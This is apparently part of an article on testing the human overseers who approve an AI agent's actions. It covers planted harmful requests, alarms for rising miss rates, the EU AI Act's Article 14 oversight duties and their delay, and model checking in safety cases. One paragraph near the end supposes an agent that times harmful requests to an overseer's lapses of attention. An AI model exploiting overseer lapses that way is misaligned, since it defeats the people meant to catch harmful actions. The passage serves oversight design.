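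Planted requests would produce data very slowly. At two per session, ten sessions yield 20 results. If the organisation raised an alarm whenever an overseer missed at least five of the 20, it would detect a jump in the miss rate from 10% to 30% about three times out of four, with a 4% chance of a false alarm if the rate were still 10%. After such a jump, the overseer would let through more harm than the model predicted during those ten sessions. Combining results from several overseers would reveal the change sooner if the same update affected all of them.

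The organisation should therefore run a check after any change it knows about, without waiting for an alarm. It could restrict a new version of the agent to reversible actions until overseers have completed a new batch of planted requests. Zhu and Cai similarly propose giving an agent more freedom to act only where there is evidence of, among other things, failure detection, safe recovery and calibrated human control. A redesigned approval screen or access to a new account should also prompt a check, even if the AI model stays the same.

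### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act may create a demand for this kind of evidence. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the consolidated text of July 2026, people must be able to oversee a high-risk AI system effectively while it is in use. The provider, which develops the system, must enable overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do the following:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults
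- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- interrupt the system and bring it safely to a halt.

Two competent people must also separately verify each identification made by certain biometric systems before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions, such as for law enforcement. Whether an AI agent counts as high-risk depends on its use, so an agent that ranks job applicants generally would, but one that edits a company's website generally wouldn't.

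These duties don't apply yet. On 29 June 2026, member states gave final approval to an amendment postponing them, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now lists start dates of 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in Annex III of the Act and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that one reason for the delay was to have technical standards and guidelines ready first.

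Article 14 specifies no catch rate, response time or maximum workload. A standard could specify them, but the relevant one, prEN 18229-1, was still in development in December 2025, according to a non-binding guide from Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025). The guide lists "forced error" as a measure for awareness, which apparently means deliberately introducing mistakes.

The duty on automation bias is particularly hard to test. An overseer may define automation bias correctly and still approve a dangerous command. *Automation bias in the AI Act* examines how difficult this duty is to enforce, and argues that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address how design and context cause the bias. A company that sells an agent can't know whether a customer will give the overseer 20 requests a day or 2,000.

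Other safety rules do set numerical limits. The EU requires cars to warn a driver who looks away for too long, and its aviation rules limit continuous screening of baggage X-rays to 20 minutes. But Buser and colleagues report that the 20-minute limit doesn't come from research on baggage screening, and their field study suggests that 30 or 40 minutes may be acceptable. A limit copied from another job to AI overseers could be equally arbitrary.

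### Model checking in a safety case

A safety case is an argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It divides that claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. Model checking could support some of the claims about an overseer, but others need trials with people or tests of the organisation's systems.

| Claim | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| No irreversible action can bypass approval | Model checking of the workflow, and attempts to bypass the real system |
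| Overseers catch enough harmful requests | Planted requests during normal work |
| Expected misses stay below the limit for every permitted schedule | Probabilistic model checking, using the ranges from the trials |
| The rates haven't changed | Continued planting and change detection |
| The organisation can recover from the remaining misses | Recovery exercises and incident records |

The documentation template from Gaube and colleagues could help identify such claims. It documents who oversees what, with which tools and authority, and how they decide to intervene. When the researchers applied it to a hiring system, they found that responsibility could become unclear between its two official overseers, a problem that a model with a single overseer would have hidden.

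Model checking can also find weaknesses that a trial's average doesn't show. An overseer might be disengaged 5% of the time, missing 80% of harmful requests then and only 1% otherwise. The average miss rate would be just under 5%, and a long enough trial with randomly timed requests could correctly establish that it is below 5%. But an agent that waited for a lapse would still succeed 80% of the time. A model checker can find that worst case if the model includes the lapses and lets the agent choose its timing.

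A trial can also test the model. In our example, the model predicts that breaks after every 25 requests would reduce the share of harmful requests missed from 29% to 20%. Having the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size would take about 440 planted requests with breaks and 440 without. The organisation should write down the prediction beforehand and use sessions that weren't used to fit the model. If breaks make no difference, overseers may be missing harmful requests because they don't understand them, and the safety case can't rely on the model's other predictions about schedules until somebody corrects it.
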